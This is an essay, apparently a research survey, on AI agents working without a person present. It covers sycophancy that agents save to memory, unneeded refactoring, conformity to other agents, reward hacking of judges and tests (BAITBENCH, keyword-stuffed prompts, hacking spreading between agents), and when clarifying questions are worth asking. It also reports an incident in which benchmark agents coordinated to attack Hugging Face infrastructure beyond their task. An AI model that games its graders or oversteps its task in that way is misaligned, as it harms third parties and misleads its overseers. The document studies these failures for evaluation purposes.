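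Telling the agent to ignore the specific wrong suggestion removed nearly all of the loss for most combinations of model and benchmark. This confirms that the suggestions cause the loss, but it isn't a practical remedy, because a manager who knew the suggestion was wrong would not have made it.

Tests give an agent some protection against wrong suggestions if it can run them itself. On SWE-bench Verified, Wu and colleagues ordered two models to follow the wrong suggestion exactly. Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 50% of the tasks, compared with 69% when it was free to ignore the suggestion, and Gemini 3.5 Flash solved 61%, compared with 71%. Wu and colleagues attribute these successes to agents running tests and correcting course. The sales report has no such test, although the agent could recalculate the conversion from the original currency figures.

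### Work that nobody needed

An agent can also defer to a request by doing too much. *Your Wish Is My Commit* (Jiang, Sabouri and colleagues, 2026) studies this in refactoring, or reorganising code without changing what it does. A simulated developer asked Codex and Claude Code, running five models between them, to refactor each of 60 programs ten times in a row. The programs were already in good order, and the requests never named a file, a fault or a reason. The researchers expected a well-calibrated agent to make one pass at most and then decline.

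Only 454 of the 3,000 turns left the code unchanged. On the 50 short programs that implement standard algorithms, the agents changed an average of 8 to 31 times a program's original length, depending on the model, before first leaving it alone. Measures of code quality improved sharply after the first pass and barely afterwards, while the programs kept growing. Claude Opus 4.8 stopped earliest on these programs, at about the third turn on average, but when the requests continued it started editing again and changed a further amount of code nearly seven times the original length.

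Agents often edited the code in the same turn in which they declared it finished. On the ten larger programs, which were student coursework, Opus 4.8 did this in 72% of the turns with such a declaration. That figure is less certain than it looks, because Jiang and colleagues found the declarations with a keyword search and treated the results inconsistently. When they checked the search, they counted every flagged turn that contained edits as a false alarm, but they counted the same kind of turn as a contradiction in the 72%. The figure could therefore include turns in which an agent tidied one function and remarked that the others needed no change.

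The experiment does not test autonomous execution, because the user repeats the same request nine times. An agent that received the request once would make the first pass, which did improve the code, and stop. But a harness can also repeat a request, for instance by sending "continue" until a time limit runs out. "Clean up the sales database" also has no natural end point, so an agent working on it alone has to decide when the work is done. These results give little reason to trust that decision, although the agents in the experiment were deciding under repeated requests.

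### Claims that outlast the conversation

Some agents keep notes between sessions, and these notes can carry a user's claim into unattended work. Earlier experiments by Jain and colleagues and by Zhao and colleagues supplied the notes in advance. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents write such notes themselves.

Each of the benchmark's 1,600 tasks has two chats. In the first, a user makes a doubtful claim over five turns. The researchers then erase the conversation and open a new chat with three neutral questions, so the claim can survive only in the agent's own notes. In one task, the user claims that people should never throw things away and should catalogue every object instead. The agent records this as a preference. Later, when the user asks for a decluttering guide for clients and doesn't mention the method, the agent tells the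 clients to catalogue everything.

Mao and colleagues ran the tasks with 16 models on two agent frameworks, Hermes-Agent and OpenClaw. A judge model scored whether the later answers sided with the claim, used it in their reasoning, treated it as fact or extended it. The average failure rate on these four measures was 68.1% when the agent had saved the claim and 35.6% when it had not. An agent inclined to accept a claim may be more likely both to save it and to repeat it later, which would exaggerate the difference. But the gap was still 28 percentage points when comparing runs of the same task, and 25 when comparing runs of the same model on the same framework.

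The second chat still has a user, but that user applies no pressure and never mentions the claim. In that respect, the chat is like a scheduled job that starts with whatever is in its memory.

In its notes, the agent often treated a claim as more settled than the user had. In 38.8% of runs it recorded the claim as a settled preference, a background fact or a procedure for future use, and in 25% the note no longer showed that the claim came from the user. An agent that reads "last quarter's fall was a currency error" in its own files has less reason to check it than one that reads "the manager thinks last quarter's fall was a currency error". Saved claims also affected unrelated subjects. When later questions were about a different domain, the failure rate was 43% with a saved claim and 18% without one.

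Newer models fail much less often overall. Under Hermes-Agent, the failure rate was 71% for GPT-5.5 and 15% for GPT-6-Sol. Across the four model families with a recent successor, the newest models challenged users more often and saved fewer claims to memory. But a saved claim still raised their failure rate from 17% to 41%, so memory accounts for a larger share of their remaining failures.

Mao and colleagues tried several remedies on one model, MiniMax-M3. When the user took the claim back in conversation, failures under Hermes-Agent fell only from 36% to 34% on questions in the same domain. Asking the agent to correct or delete its note lowered failures to 30%, and telling it to treat every note as unverified lowered them to 28%. The last remedy suits unattended work best, because a developer can put it in the harness once and nobody has to remember which claims the agent saved.

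### The agent's own earlier work

During a long job, an agent mostly reads its own text, and it can defer to that text too. Petrov and colleagues tested this by asking a model to invent a theorem, secretly replacing its answer with a false theorem from BrokenMath, and then asking it to prove "its own" result. GPT-5 and GPT-OSS-120B did about as well as when a user supplied the false theorem. The weaker models accepted it up to 15.6 percentage points more often. If the sales agent wrote "currency error" in its working notes on Friday night, a weaker model might defend it on Saturday more firmly than if the manager had written it.

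Self-review can help, though, even without a human in the conversation. When Qwen3-4B, a small model, ran as an agent that repeatedly checked and revised its own proofs, the rate fell from 55.5% to 43.1%. It fell to 32.1% when Petrov and colleagues also warned the solver and the checker about false premises.

Letting a model choose among its own answers helped less. Two Qwen models each wrote four answers, then judged their own answers in a knockout tournament to pick the best. Their sycophancy rates fell by 5 and 8 points, but remained far above what a perfect judge would have achieved with the same answers. Often the model had caught the false statement in at least one of its four answers but preferred an answer that "proved" it.

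### Other agents

Many harnesses divide a job among several agents, and the agents' agreement takes the place of the user's approval. The clearest evidence that such agreement can mislead an agent comes from *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (Qu, Fu and Hu, 2026). A model answered a multiple-choice question, saw the answers of six simulated colleagues, and answered again. It changed 16% of its right answers to wrong ones when the colleagues were divided, and 63% when all six gave the same wrong answer. Unanimous correct colleagues had less effect, raising the share of wrong answers that the model corrected from 33% to 52%.

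Part of this asymmetry arises because the questions a model gets wrong at first are usually harder. The colleagues also gave answers without reasons, which may be enough to make a model doubt a correct answer but not to explain a difficult one. The experiment used four small models from 2024, and their results varied widely. When all the colleagues gave a wrong answer, Qwen2.5-7B changed 96% of its correct answers, while Gemma-2-9B changed only 18%.

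How often a model conforms also depends on whether its colleagues are described as AI or human. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) showed 12 open-weight models (models published for anyone to run) a unanimous wrong answer from seven participants. The models gave up their own judgment for that answer in 13.3% of trials when the participants had no label, 17.4% when the prompt described them as AI assistants like the model, and 11.8% when it described them as human. Reasoning step by step before answering halved the rate for unlabelled participants to 6.7%. The difference between AI and human colleagues is modest, but it means replacing people with agents would not make these models more independent.

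Current models resist the dangerous kinds of pressure well. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu and colleagues, 2026) put 19 models into small teams in which a scripted teammate caused trouble. The flagship models of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic passed at least 93% of the tests in which the teammate pushed for an unsafe shortcut. They did much worse in negotiations where the teammate demanded a particular split and threatened to leave. Their instructions were to find the deal with the highest combined score. They asked what the teammate needed in 99% of runs but accepted its weaker offer in 81%, though most of these deals kept most of the available value.

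Their refusals also became less reliable in larger teams, where collective pressure led to more unsafe approvals. Wu, Pappu and colleagues cite a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity benchmark found a way to communicate and joined an attack on the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents had recognised that this was outside their task. No user had pressed them to do it, and METR put their participation down partly to a general inclination to help their peers.

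### Satisfying a grader

An agent that works alone usually gets feedback from software, such as a test suite or another model that scores its output. Developers also use such graders in training, in place of the human raters whose preferences encouraged sycophancy. The flaw is similar, because a grader can also reward something other than good work. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) expresses this as a sum:

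judge's score = true quality + the judge's biases + noise.

The biases can include favoring long answers, agreement, and answers that claim to be correct. Training raises the total score, and it may do so by raising the part that comes from these biases. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means earning a high score without doing what the score is supposed to measure.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a program that automatically rewrote an agent's prompt to raise the agent's scores from a judge model. The judge gave extra weight to certain keywords, and the program's changes made the agent open every explanation with a standard passage full of them. This broke no rules and raised the scores, although the passage added nothing. The developers had tuned the judge until it agreed with human labels on 80% of a set of 15 cases, but it agreed on only 52% of the full set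 of 54.

People flatter their managers in a similar way, by learning which phrases their managers like. A manager's preferences may change from week to week, but a grader applies the same bias to every answer, so developers can measure and correct it.

Agents often have enough information to recognise an illegitimate shortcut. *BAITBENCH* (2026) plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks and records whether agents take them. Two judges both labelled 681 runs as reward hacking. In 59% of those runs, the agent identified the shortcut or questioned the method in its written account. In 43%, it identified the shortcut and presented it as a successful strategy. A manager might catch the problem by reading such an account closely, but not by reading only the score.

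Reward hacking can also spread between agents. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) found that some agents that did not reward hack began to do so when they used code or plans from agents that did. Code review reduced the number of reward-hacked results that reached the end of the process, but separate reviewing agents sometimes rejected genuine solutions too.

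### What working alone removes

Working alone does remove the pressure that builds up while the agent works. In one τ²-bench conversation, for example, an airline customer demands compensation for a flight that has already landed safely, and the agent correctly refuses. The customer asks whether the agent is calling them a liar and demands a supervisor. The agent still understands the policy, but it concludes that further argument is pointless and transfers the customer to a human, which the benchmark counts as a failure. If the same demand had come in a single written request, the agent could have refused it and closed the case.

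The benefit of removing the person from the conversation depends on how that person would have behaved. With a customer who accepted a full explanation, insistence added only about two percentage points to a loss of 30%. Insistence had a much larger effect in Tang and colleagues' longer disputes. In the refactoring study, most of the unnecessary edits came after the first request, so a developer who asked once and left would have avoided them.

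Users who are wrong and persistent therefore benefit most from leaving the conversation. A manager who mentions the currency theory once and then listens to the answer gains little by leaving, because the request already contains the theory. A manager who would have rejected the agent's first three explanations gains more, unless the harness also loads notes from their last argument.

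## When a clarifying question is worth its cost

An agent that works alone can't ask a person clarifying questions to get information missing from its instructions, such as which months a sales report should cover. How much this matters depends on how likely the agent is to guess wrong, and on how much trouble a wrong guess would cause compared with asking.

### The basic rule

Suppose the agent's best guess is that the manager means calendar quarters. Call the chance that this is wrong *e*, and the loss from a wrong guess *L*. An agent that guesses loses *e* × *L* on average. An agent that asks avoids this loss, provided the answer is right, but the question has a cost *c* in the manager's time. The agent should therefore ask when

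*e* × *L* > *c*.

Suppose the chance of error (*e*) is 40%, redoing the report would take 50 minutes (*L*), and the question would take five minutes of the manager's time (*c*). Guessing would waste 20 minutes on average, so the agent should ask. If the agent finds that the manager's last ten reports all used calendar quarters, the chance of error might fall to 5%. Guessing would then waste only 2.5 minutes on average, so the agent should guess. Asking and guessing break even when *e* = *c* ÷ *L*, which here is 10%.

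Now suppose the agent will also send the report to the company's investors. It can't take the report back, and the damage from a wrong one equals 5,000 minutes of work. Even at a 5% chance of error, the expected loss is 250 minutes, so the agent should ask. The break-even chance of error is now 0.1%.

A developer could instead tell the agent to ask whenever it is less than 90% sure. That would work for the internal report but not for the one that goes to investors. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) objects to confidence thresholds in general because they ignore the stakes. In one of its experiments, an agent asked yes-or-no questions to identify either an animal, for one point, or a patient's disease, for ten. Each question carried the same penalty in both tasks. An agent that took the stakes into account kept questioning the patient for several rounds after a threshold-based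 agent had stopped.

An agent can sometimes cover both interpretations instead of guessing or asking. The sales agent could include both sets of months and let the manager ignore one, which might waste two minutes of the manager's time. A five-minute question then isn't worth asking, even if a guess has a 40% chance of being wrong.

### What information is worth

The rule is a special case of an older idea, the value of information, which is how much learning something before acting is expected to improve the outcome. In *Information Value Theory* (1966), Ronald Howard considered a construction company bidding for a contract that goes to the lowest bidder. To decide how much to pay to learn the lowest rival bid in advance, the company can compare the profit it expects from its best bid now with the profit it would expect if it could adjust its bid to that rival bid. The difference is the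 most it should pay.

Dong and colleagues apply the same calculation to an agent's questions:

value of a question = average value of the best action after each possible answer − value of the best action now.

The average weights each answer by its probability. In the sales report example, the best action without asking has an expected loss of 20 minutes, and the best action after either answer has none, so asking saves an expected 20 minutes, minus the time it takes to ask. An answer that would not change what the agent does is worth nothing. If the company's fiscal year began in January, fiscal and calendar quarters would be the same, and the agent would have no reason to ask which the manager meant.

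To estimate these quantities, Dong and colleagues had a language model list what the user might want and assign a probability to each possibility. The model then simulated the user's answers to a question and revised the probabilities after each answer. This method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 combinations of conditions. It did worse when the penalty for asking a question was high. With Gemini 2.5 Flash and the highest penalty, it scored −0.96 in the guessing games, while an agent that asked nothing would have scored zero. The method had apparently overestimated the value of its questions.

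Someone also has to express the user's effort in the same units as the result. Dong and colleagues give every question the same penalty, so a tenth interruption counts no more than the first. They acknowledge that this is a simplification.

The idea of an assistant that weighs the burden of interrupting people is much older than language models. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, a Microsoft program that read incoming email and offered to schedule meetings. LookOut estimated the probability that the user wanted this help, then did nothing, asked, or opened the calendar, whichever had the highest expected value.

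Suppose each option is scored from 0 to 1. Opening the calendar scores 1 if the user wants it and 0 otherwise. Doing nothing scores 0.2 if the user wants the calendar and 1 otherwise, and asking scores 0.8 either way. LookOut should do nothing when the probability that the user wants the calendar is below 25%, ask when it is between 25% and 80%, and open the calendar when it is above 80%. If the user is busy and asking scores only 0.6, LookOut should ask only when the probability is between 50% and 60%. If asking scores less than about 0.56, LookOut should never ask.

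### Information gain

Many recent methods choose the question expected to reduce uncertainty most, regardless of the stakes. This expected reduction, called expected information gain, is the uncertainty before the question minus the average uncertainty after the answer. It is often measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs* (2026) traces the measure to the statistician Dennis Lindley in 1956.

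Information gain can rank questions in the opposite order from their value. Suppose the sales agent also doesn't know whether the manager wants a blue or a green chart, and changing the colour would take one minute. The figures below assume that the manager's answers are always right.

| Question | Chance of a wrong guess | Information gain | Expected loss avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue or green chart? | 50% | 1.00 bit | 0.5 minutes |
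| Which quarters, for the internal report? | 40% | 0.97 bits | 20 minutes |
| Which quarters, for the investors? | 5% | 0.29 bits | 250 minutes |

In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) criticise information gain because it can favour questions that have little to do with how well the task turns out.

Information gain is convenient for training because nobody has to estimate the losses. In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to decide when a customer-service agent should ask the customer a question. The reward for each question was the increase, after the customer answered, in the probability the model assigned to the customer's true goal. The reward for not asking was zero. The simulated customer revealed details only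 in response to specific questions, because otherwise the model could have earned rewards by asking something generic like "Can you tell me more?"

On two parts of τ-bench, the agent completed 15.4% of tasks without clarification, 14.9% with the untrained model, and 17.8% with the trained model. The gain is small, but the trained model averaged only 1.3 clarification turns per task, compared with 4.2 for the untrained model. The reward doesn't account for the customer's time, since any question that makes the true goal even slightly more probable earns more than not asking.

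### When the person can correct the result

If someone is there to read it, a wrong draft can prompt them to supply the missing fact as well as a question can. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues therefore include later corrections when they compare asking with acting. In their experiments on ambiguous questions, this comparison often showed no advantage to asking over answering and letting the user correct the answer.

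The same adjustment to the basic rule shows what changes when the manager leaves. Let *d* be the chance that the manager notices a wrong guess early, and *r* the cost of correcting it then. The expected loss from guessing becomes

*e* × [*d* × *r* + (1 − *d*) × *L*].

Suppose the manager is watching, would notice the wrong months nine times in ten, and needs six minutes to correct the agent. With a 40% chance of error and 50 minutes of rework for an error that gets through, guessing loses about 4.2 minutes on average. A question takes five minutes, so the agent should start without asking. If the agent works overnight with nobody watching, *d* is zero and guessing loses 20 minutes on average again. An agent about to work alone therefore has reason to ask questions that would be a nuisance in a live conversation, and to ask them before the manager goes home.

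In a second set of experiments, on household tasks, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' method satisfied 56% to 59% of the user's preferences. A model fine-tuned for the task satisfied 44% while asking about five times as many questions.

### Several agents and one busy person

The missing fact may also be in the agent's files, and the person who could supply it may be dealing with other agents. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) gives the example of two coding agents both waiting for the same person. One is building a daily sales report and needs to know which time zone defines a business day. The other is building a checkout and needs to know whether customers can combine a coupon with a loyalty discount.

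The model divides time into periods. In each period, an agent can search its files for the missing fact or do work that doesn't depend on it. It can also submit a question, which waits until the person is free, and withdraw it if a search succeeds first. The person is available in only some periods and answers at most one question in each. Delays, searches, notifications and answers all have costs, and the aim is to minimize the total.

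Let *p* be the chance that the files contain the fact, and α the chance that one search finds it if they do. After *k* failed searches, the chance that the next one succeeds is

*q*(*k*) = *p* × α × (1 − α)^*k* ÷ [1 − *p* + *p* × (1 − α)^*k*].

With *p* = 0.6 and α = 0.5, the first search succeeds with probability 0.30, the second with 0.21 if the first has failed, and the third with 0.14 if both have failed. The chance falls because each failure is evidence that the fact isn't in the files. After two failures, the probability that they contain it has dropped from 60% to 27%.

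Wang and colleagues prove that, for an agent with no other work left, the best policy depends only on the number of failed searches. One threshold determines when the agent should ask, and another when it should stop searching after it has asked. The thresholds differ because a successful search avoids interrupting the person with a notification only if it happens before the agent asks. A later success still saves the person the effort of answering and the agent the wait.

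In one example, each period of delay costs 1, an answer costs 1, a search costs 0.1, and the person is available half the time. After asking, the agent should search whenever the person is unavailable, until five searches have failed. If notifying the person costs 1.5 or less, the agent should ask at once. If it costs 8, the agent should ask after three failed searches, and if it costs 60, after six.

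An agent with other work to do has more reason to ask early, because it can do that work while it waits for the answer, whereas searching takes time away from the work. In an example from Wang and colleagues, the files have an even chance of containing the fact, and one search shows whether they do. If the agent has no other work, it should search first, and the person ends up answering half the time. If it has one period of work left, it should ask immediately, and the person answers three-quarters of the time. So if the sales agent still has to total the returns, it should ask about the quarters first and total the returns while it waits.

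The option to withdraw a question can also lead an agent to ask more. In the same case, this option lowers the total cost from 3.60 to 3.55 but raises the chance that the person has to answer from 50% to 75%. The number of questions is therefore a poor measure of how well an agent uses someone's time.

### Why each agent can't rank its own question

Wang and colleagues prove that when several agents have questions, no priority ranking based on each question's own urgency and its chance of being answered by a search is always optimal. In their counterexample, the person is always available, and three agents have nothing left to do but find their missing facts. Task A is urgent, with a delay cost of 4 per period and a 75% chance that its files contain the answer. Task B has a delay cost of 1 and a 10% chance that its files contain the answer. Task C has a delay cost of 0.5, and only the person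 can answer it. The table gives the lowest expected total cost for each choice of which question to answer first.

| Tasks | Answer A first | Answer B first | Answer C first |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 6.100 | 6.135 | – |
| A, B and C | 7.650 | 7.360 | 7.860 |

With only A and B, the person should answer A's urgent question first, because delaying B does little harm. When C joins them, answering A first would probably leave both B and C waiting. It is better to answer B while A searches, since A will probably find its own answer and leave the person free for C. A score calculated separately for each task would have to rank A above B in the first case and B above A in the second, although neither task has changed.

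Wang and colleagues instead calculate the cost of sharing one person for each pair of tasks, then add these costs up. In 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks, this method came within 0.07% of the optimum on average. It cost 18% less than always asking and 29% less than searching once before asking. It also worked in a case study where GPT-6.1 Sol did purchasing tasks with a scripted human. When searches were expensive and the human was rarely available, it cost 11% less than a policy that ignored the competition for the human's attention, although the saving varied widely across only ten trials. It saved nothing when searches were expensive but the human was always available.

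Agents in this model never act on a guess, so we can't use it to decide whether the sales agent should guess. It does show that *c* in the basic rule should include waiting time as well as the five minutes of attention. If the agent finds on Friday night that it's unclear which quarters the manager meant, and the report is due first thing on Monday, waiting for an answer could do more harm than guessing wrong.

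### What the rule assumes

The calculations so far depend on three assumptions, any of which can be wrong: the agent knows how uncertain it is, the person's answer is correct, and asking does not itself change what the person or the agent believes.

An agent's uncertainty is calibrated if the agent is wrong 5% of the time when it estimates a 5% chance of error. Suppose the sales agent estimates 5% but the true figure is 40%. It guesses and loses 20 minutes on average, 15 more than a question would have taken. If it instead estimates 40% when the true figure is 5%, it spends five minutes on a question when guessing would have lost 2.5 on average, so it wastes only 2.5 minutes. Overconfidence therefore wastes more time here, and it also keeps the agent from asking the question that would have shown it was overconfident.

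Shaikh's *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) analyses the related problem of when an agent should hand its work to a stronger model. If the agent uses the break-even threshold, its average excess loss is at most the loss from an error times the average gap between its estimated and true chances of success. In the sales example, this limit is 50 × 0.35 = 17.5 minutes, and the actual excess is 15. In a simulation, Shaikh made some failing cases look like successes. As the share of failures disguised this way rose to 30%, accuracy fell from 95% to 86%, and the agent asked for help less often. A better decision rule can't fix this, because the rule relies on the agent's mistaken estimate. Dong and colleagues found their models reasonably well calibrated when guessing animals but less so when diagnosing diseases, where mistakes were more serious.

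If the person's answer can be wrong, asking reduces the risk without removing it. Let *m* be the chance that the manager's answer is wrong. An agent that simply follows the answer should ask when

(*e* − *m*) × *L* > *c*.

Shaikh derives an equivalent condition for the stronger model. For a question about the internal report to be worth asking, the manager must be wrong less than 30% of the time, given the agent's 40% chance of error. For the report to investors, where the agent's chance of error is 5%, the manager must be wrong less than 4.9% of the time. High stakes alone don't justify a question if the person knows no more than the agent, as might be the case if the agent asked the manager why sales fell. An agent could limit the damage from a mistaken answer by treating it as evidence to weigh against its files.

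The wording of a question can sway the answer. If the agent writes "You mean calendar quarters, right?", a busy manager may agree without thinking. In the worst case the manager would say yes whether or not the guess was right, so the chance of error stays at 40% and the question has wasted five minutes. The agent may then treat its guess as confirmed and stop looking for the company's fiscal calendar. Dong and colleagues limit their agents to yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions so that a model can calculate the probability of every answer, but a list of options can also mislead a person whose answer isn't on it.

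Asking also reopens the conversation, so the manager's reply can sway the agent. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the manager adds the currency theory to the answer, a 30% chance that the agent then gives in, and a report with the wrong explanation wastes 60 minutes. This adds 0.5 × 0.3 × 60 = 9 minutes to the expected time lost by asking, for a total of 14. If a guess has a 40% chance of being wrong, the agent should still ask. But the break-even chance of error rises from 10% to 28%, so at 20% the agent should ask a manager who will only answer the question, and guess if the manager is likely to argue about currencies as well.

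## How well agents ask, and what is lost when they cannot

An agent that never asks questions loses no answers when the person leaves. The cost of closing the question channel therefore depends on how much the answers would have improved the work, and on whether the agent would have asked for them. To separate the two, researchers run the same task under three conditions: a complete instruction, an incomplete one with nobody to ask, and an incomplete one with a simulated person who answers questions. The questions then recover this much of the loss:

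share recovered = (score with questions − score without) ÷ (score with complete instruction − score without).

If the sales agent succeeds 80% of the time with a complete request, 40% with the vague one, and 70% with the vague one when it can ask questions, then asking questions recovers three-quarters of the 40 percentage points lost to vagueness.

### What the answers are worth

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) is an early test of how well agents ask for missing details and how much asking helps. It used the 500 software faults in SWE-bench Verified, each of which has a detailed written report. GPT-4o shortened the reports, removing details such as error messages and code. Agents worked from the full report, from the short one alone, or from the short one with a simulated user who had the full report. If a question went beyond the full report, the user replied that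 they didn't have that information.

All six models repaired significantly more faults when they could ask questions, with gains of up to 74% over working from the short report alone. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its score with full reports, while Llama 3.1 70B reached 54%. Claude Sonnet 4 took about 75 steps per fault when it could ask, compared with 65 when it could not.

These gains show how much the answers helped, but not how well the agents judged when to ask, because the prompt required them to ask. Without that instruction, the models almost never asked. The simulated user also knew which files needed changing, but people who report faults often don't. Claude Haiku 3.5 fixed 37% of the faults when it got file locations and 25% when it didn't.

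The loss was still large in tests from October 2026. For *SWE-Clar*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) built 100 tasks from software jobs on the freelance site Upwork that had each paid at least $4,000. The agent decides how long to question a simulated client, then builds the software with no further contact. This matches the previous section's advice that an agent about to work alone should ask before the manager goes home. A task counts as a success only if the software passes every test.

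| Model | No contact | Questions first | Complete requirements | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% | 62% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% | 52% |

The scores of agents that couldn't ask questions probably exaggerate how much is lost without contact. The tests require exact details, such as the command that starts the program and the format of its output, and an agent can't guess them all. A human client might accept a program that starts with a different command.

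Li and colleagues ran only these two smaller models under all three conditions. When allowed to ask questions first, GPT-6 Astra passed 67% of the tasks, Claude Opus 5 passed 63% and Claude Fable 5.1 passed 60%. Their failures could come from questions they didn't ask or from the difficulty of the programming, and only a run with complete requirements would show which.

Agents sometimes misunderstand requirements even after the client has answered. When tested, the agents wrongly explained 3% to 6% of the requirements the client had fully disclosed.

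The simulated client also knows every requirement from the start, while real requirements can emerge slowly. In the original conversations between clients and freelancers, an average of 69% of the requirements missing from the first request came out in the first quarter of the conversation's duration. The rest came later, perhaps in some cases because the client thought of them only after seeing a draft. An agent that asks all its questions before working alone would miss such requirements, however good its questions.

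### Noticing that something is missing

In a further experiment, Vijayvargiya and colleagues gave agents either the full or the short report at random and told them they could ask questions if anything was unclear. Claude Sonnet 4 failed to ask questions on 44% of the short reports and asked unnecessarily on 8% of the full ones. When the prompt stressed that questions were critical to success, these rates fell to 18% and 3%. Qwen 3 Coder never asked, whatever the prompt. With the same strong encouragement, Llama 3.1 70B asked questions on 94% of the short reports and 93% of the full ones, so whether it asked hardly depended on whether information was missing.

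Models also tend to answer without asking in ordinary chat. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) sent 20 models requests that lacked crucial information, and only one consistently asked for it.

A missing fact is harder to notice when the gap appears only after the work has begun. *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 300 tasks, half software repairs and half database queries. Human annotators planted three to five "blockers" in each task, 1,131 in all. In 42% of them a necessary fact is missing, in 36% the request is ambiguous, and in 22% it contradicts itself. One query concerns "quick pit stops" in motor racing but gives no time limit. Another requests statistics on schools in northern California but names schools in the south.

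The agent can put questions to a simulated person at any point. If a question targets a blocker, the agent receives the missing fact. Otherwise it receives only the words "irrelevant question". Trinh and colleagues score the questions with three measures:

precision = relevant questions ÷ all questions

recall = blockers resolved ÷ all blockers

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

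Suppose a task has five blockers, and an agent resolves four of them by asking 50 questions, only four of which are relevant. Its recall is 80% and its precision is 8%, so its Ask-F1 is 2 × 0.08 × 0.80 ÷ 0.88, or 14.5%. A simple average of precision and recall would be 44%. Ask-F1 therefore penalises an agent more heavily for resolving blockers by asking many irrelevant questions.

Each agent had three attempts at each task and passed if at least one succeeded. The "success" columns below compare results for complete instructions with results for incomplete ones, where the agent had to decide when to ask.

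| Model | Success, complete | Success, asking | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Database queries** | | | | | |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% | 22.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% |
| **Software repair** | | | | | |
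| GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% | 35.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% | 41.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% | 29.9% |

Success was close to zero without the question tool because of how Trinh and colleagues chose the tasks. They kept a task only if their reference models solved it no more than 5% of the time without asking, and at least one model came close to 90% with all the facts. They also rejected any blocker that an experienced developer could guess, such as a standard number of retries. The drop from one success column to the other therefore shows how well agents ask when they have no alternative, not how much they lose in ordinary work, where a guess is often right or a wrong one does little harm.

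The fall is also steeper than the recall figures might suggest, because one unresolved blocker is enough to fail a task. Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 61% of the blockers in the database tasks, which have about four each. If it had an independent 61% chance of resolving each blocker, it would resolve all four in 14% of attempts, and would do so at least once in three attempts 36% of the time. Its actual success rate was 39%.

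The simulated person is less helpful than most colleagues would be. It rejects questions that are too broad and never resolves more than one blocker per question. A colleague who was asked "What do you mean by quick pit stops, and which races?" would probably answer both parts.

In software repair, GPT-5.4 has a higher Ask-F1 than Claude Opus 4.6 but succeeded less often. Scale Labs, which publishes the benchmark's leaderboard, describes an agent with Claude's pattern as getting lucky on a few tasks. Judging by the recall figures, a simpler explanation is that Claude resolved more of the blockers, though it also asked more irrelevant questions. Those questions lower Ask-F1 and waste a person's time without making the code wrong.

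Trinh and colleagues had a model classify more than 3,600 failed runs. In the database tasks, the GPT models mostly failed because they acted confidently on wrong beliefs, and having the question tool barely changed this. The researchers conclude that Claude, by contrast, detects its uncertainty without acting on it, but they have only a little evidence for this. Among the runs in which Claude pursued the wrong goal or invented information, it recognised that it was stuck and submitted an answer anyway in 9 of 20 without the question tool and 8 of 20 with it.

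Newer models don't always ask better. In results added later, GPT-5.5 resolved 55% of the blockers in software repair and solved 32% of the tasks, compared with 27% and 1% for GPT-5.4. But Claude Opus 4.7 barely improved on Claude Opus 4.6 in recall, and precision on database queries fell from 54% to 43%.

### Looking before asking

If the manager is about to leave and the agent asks all its questions before opening any files, it may miss those it would only think to ask after seeing the data. Trinh and colleagues tested something close to this by giving Claude Opus 4.6 the description of each database task and the question tool, but no access to the database. Its recall fell from 61% to 11%. The drop would be smaller for gaps that are plain from the request, because the benchmark favours blockers that come to light during the work.

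The agents in SWE-Clar could inspect the client's files while the client was still available, which may be one reason their early questions recovered so much. In Ambig-SWE, the Claude Sonnet models also explored the code first and asked only for what they couldn't find there. Claude Sonnet 4 obtained nearly as much information with four questions per fault as Qwen 3 Coder did with six. Qwen asked immediately, sometimes about details it could have found in the code.

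So the sales agent should open the database before the manager goes home. It might then find two tables of returns that disagree, as well as the uncertainty about the quarters, and ask about both in one message.

### An open channel that goes unused

If an agent can ask its manager questions but never does, the manager learns no more by staying available for them all weekend than by going away. The manager may still feel that the agent is under supervision.

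How often agents ask for missing information depends on the harness as well as the model. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3, in each of four harnesses. They wrote 48 tasks in seven versions each, one complete and six with something ambiguous or missing, and collected 20,160 runs. They recorded whether the agent asked for information, but never answered its questions. Averaged over the incomplete versions, agents asked in 8.5% to 10.7% of runs in three of the harnesses and in 26.6% in the fourth, NullClaw. A developer can therefore more than double how often agents ask by changing only the harness.

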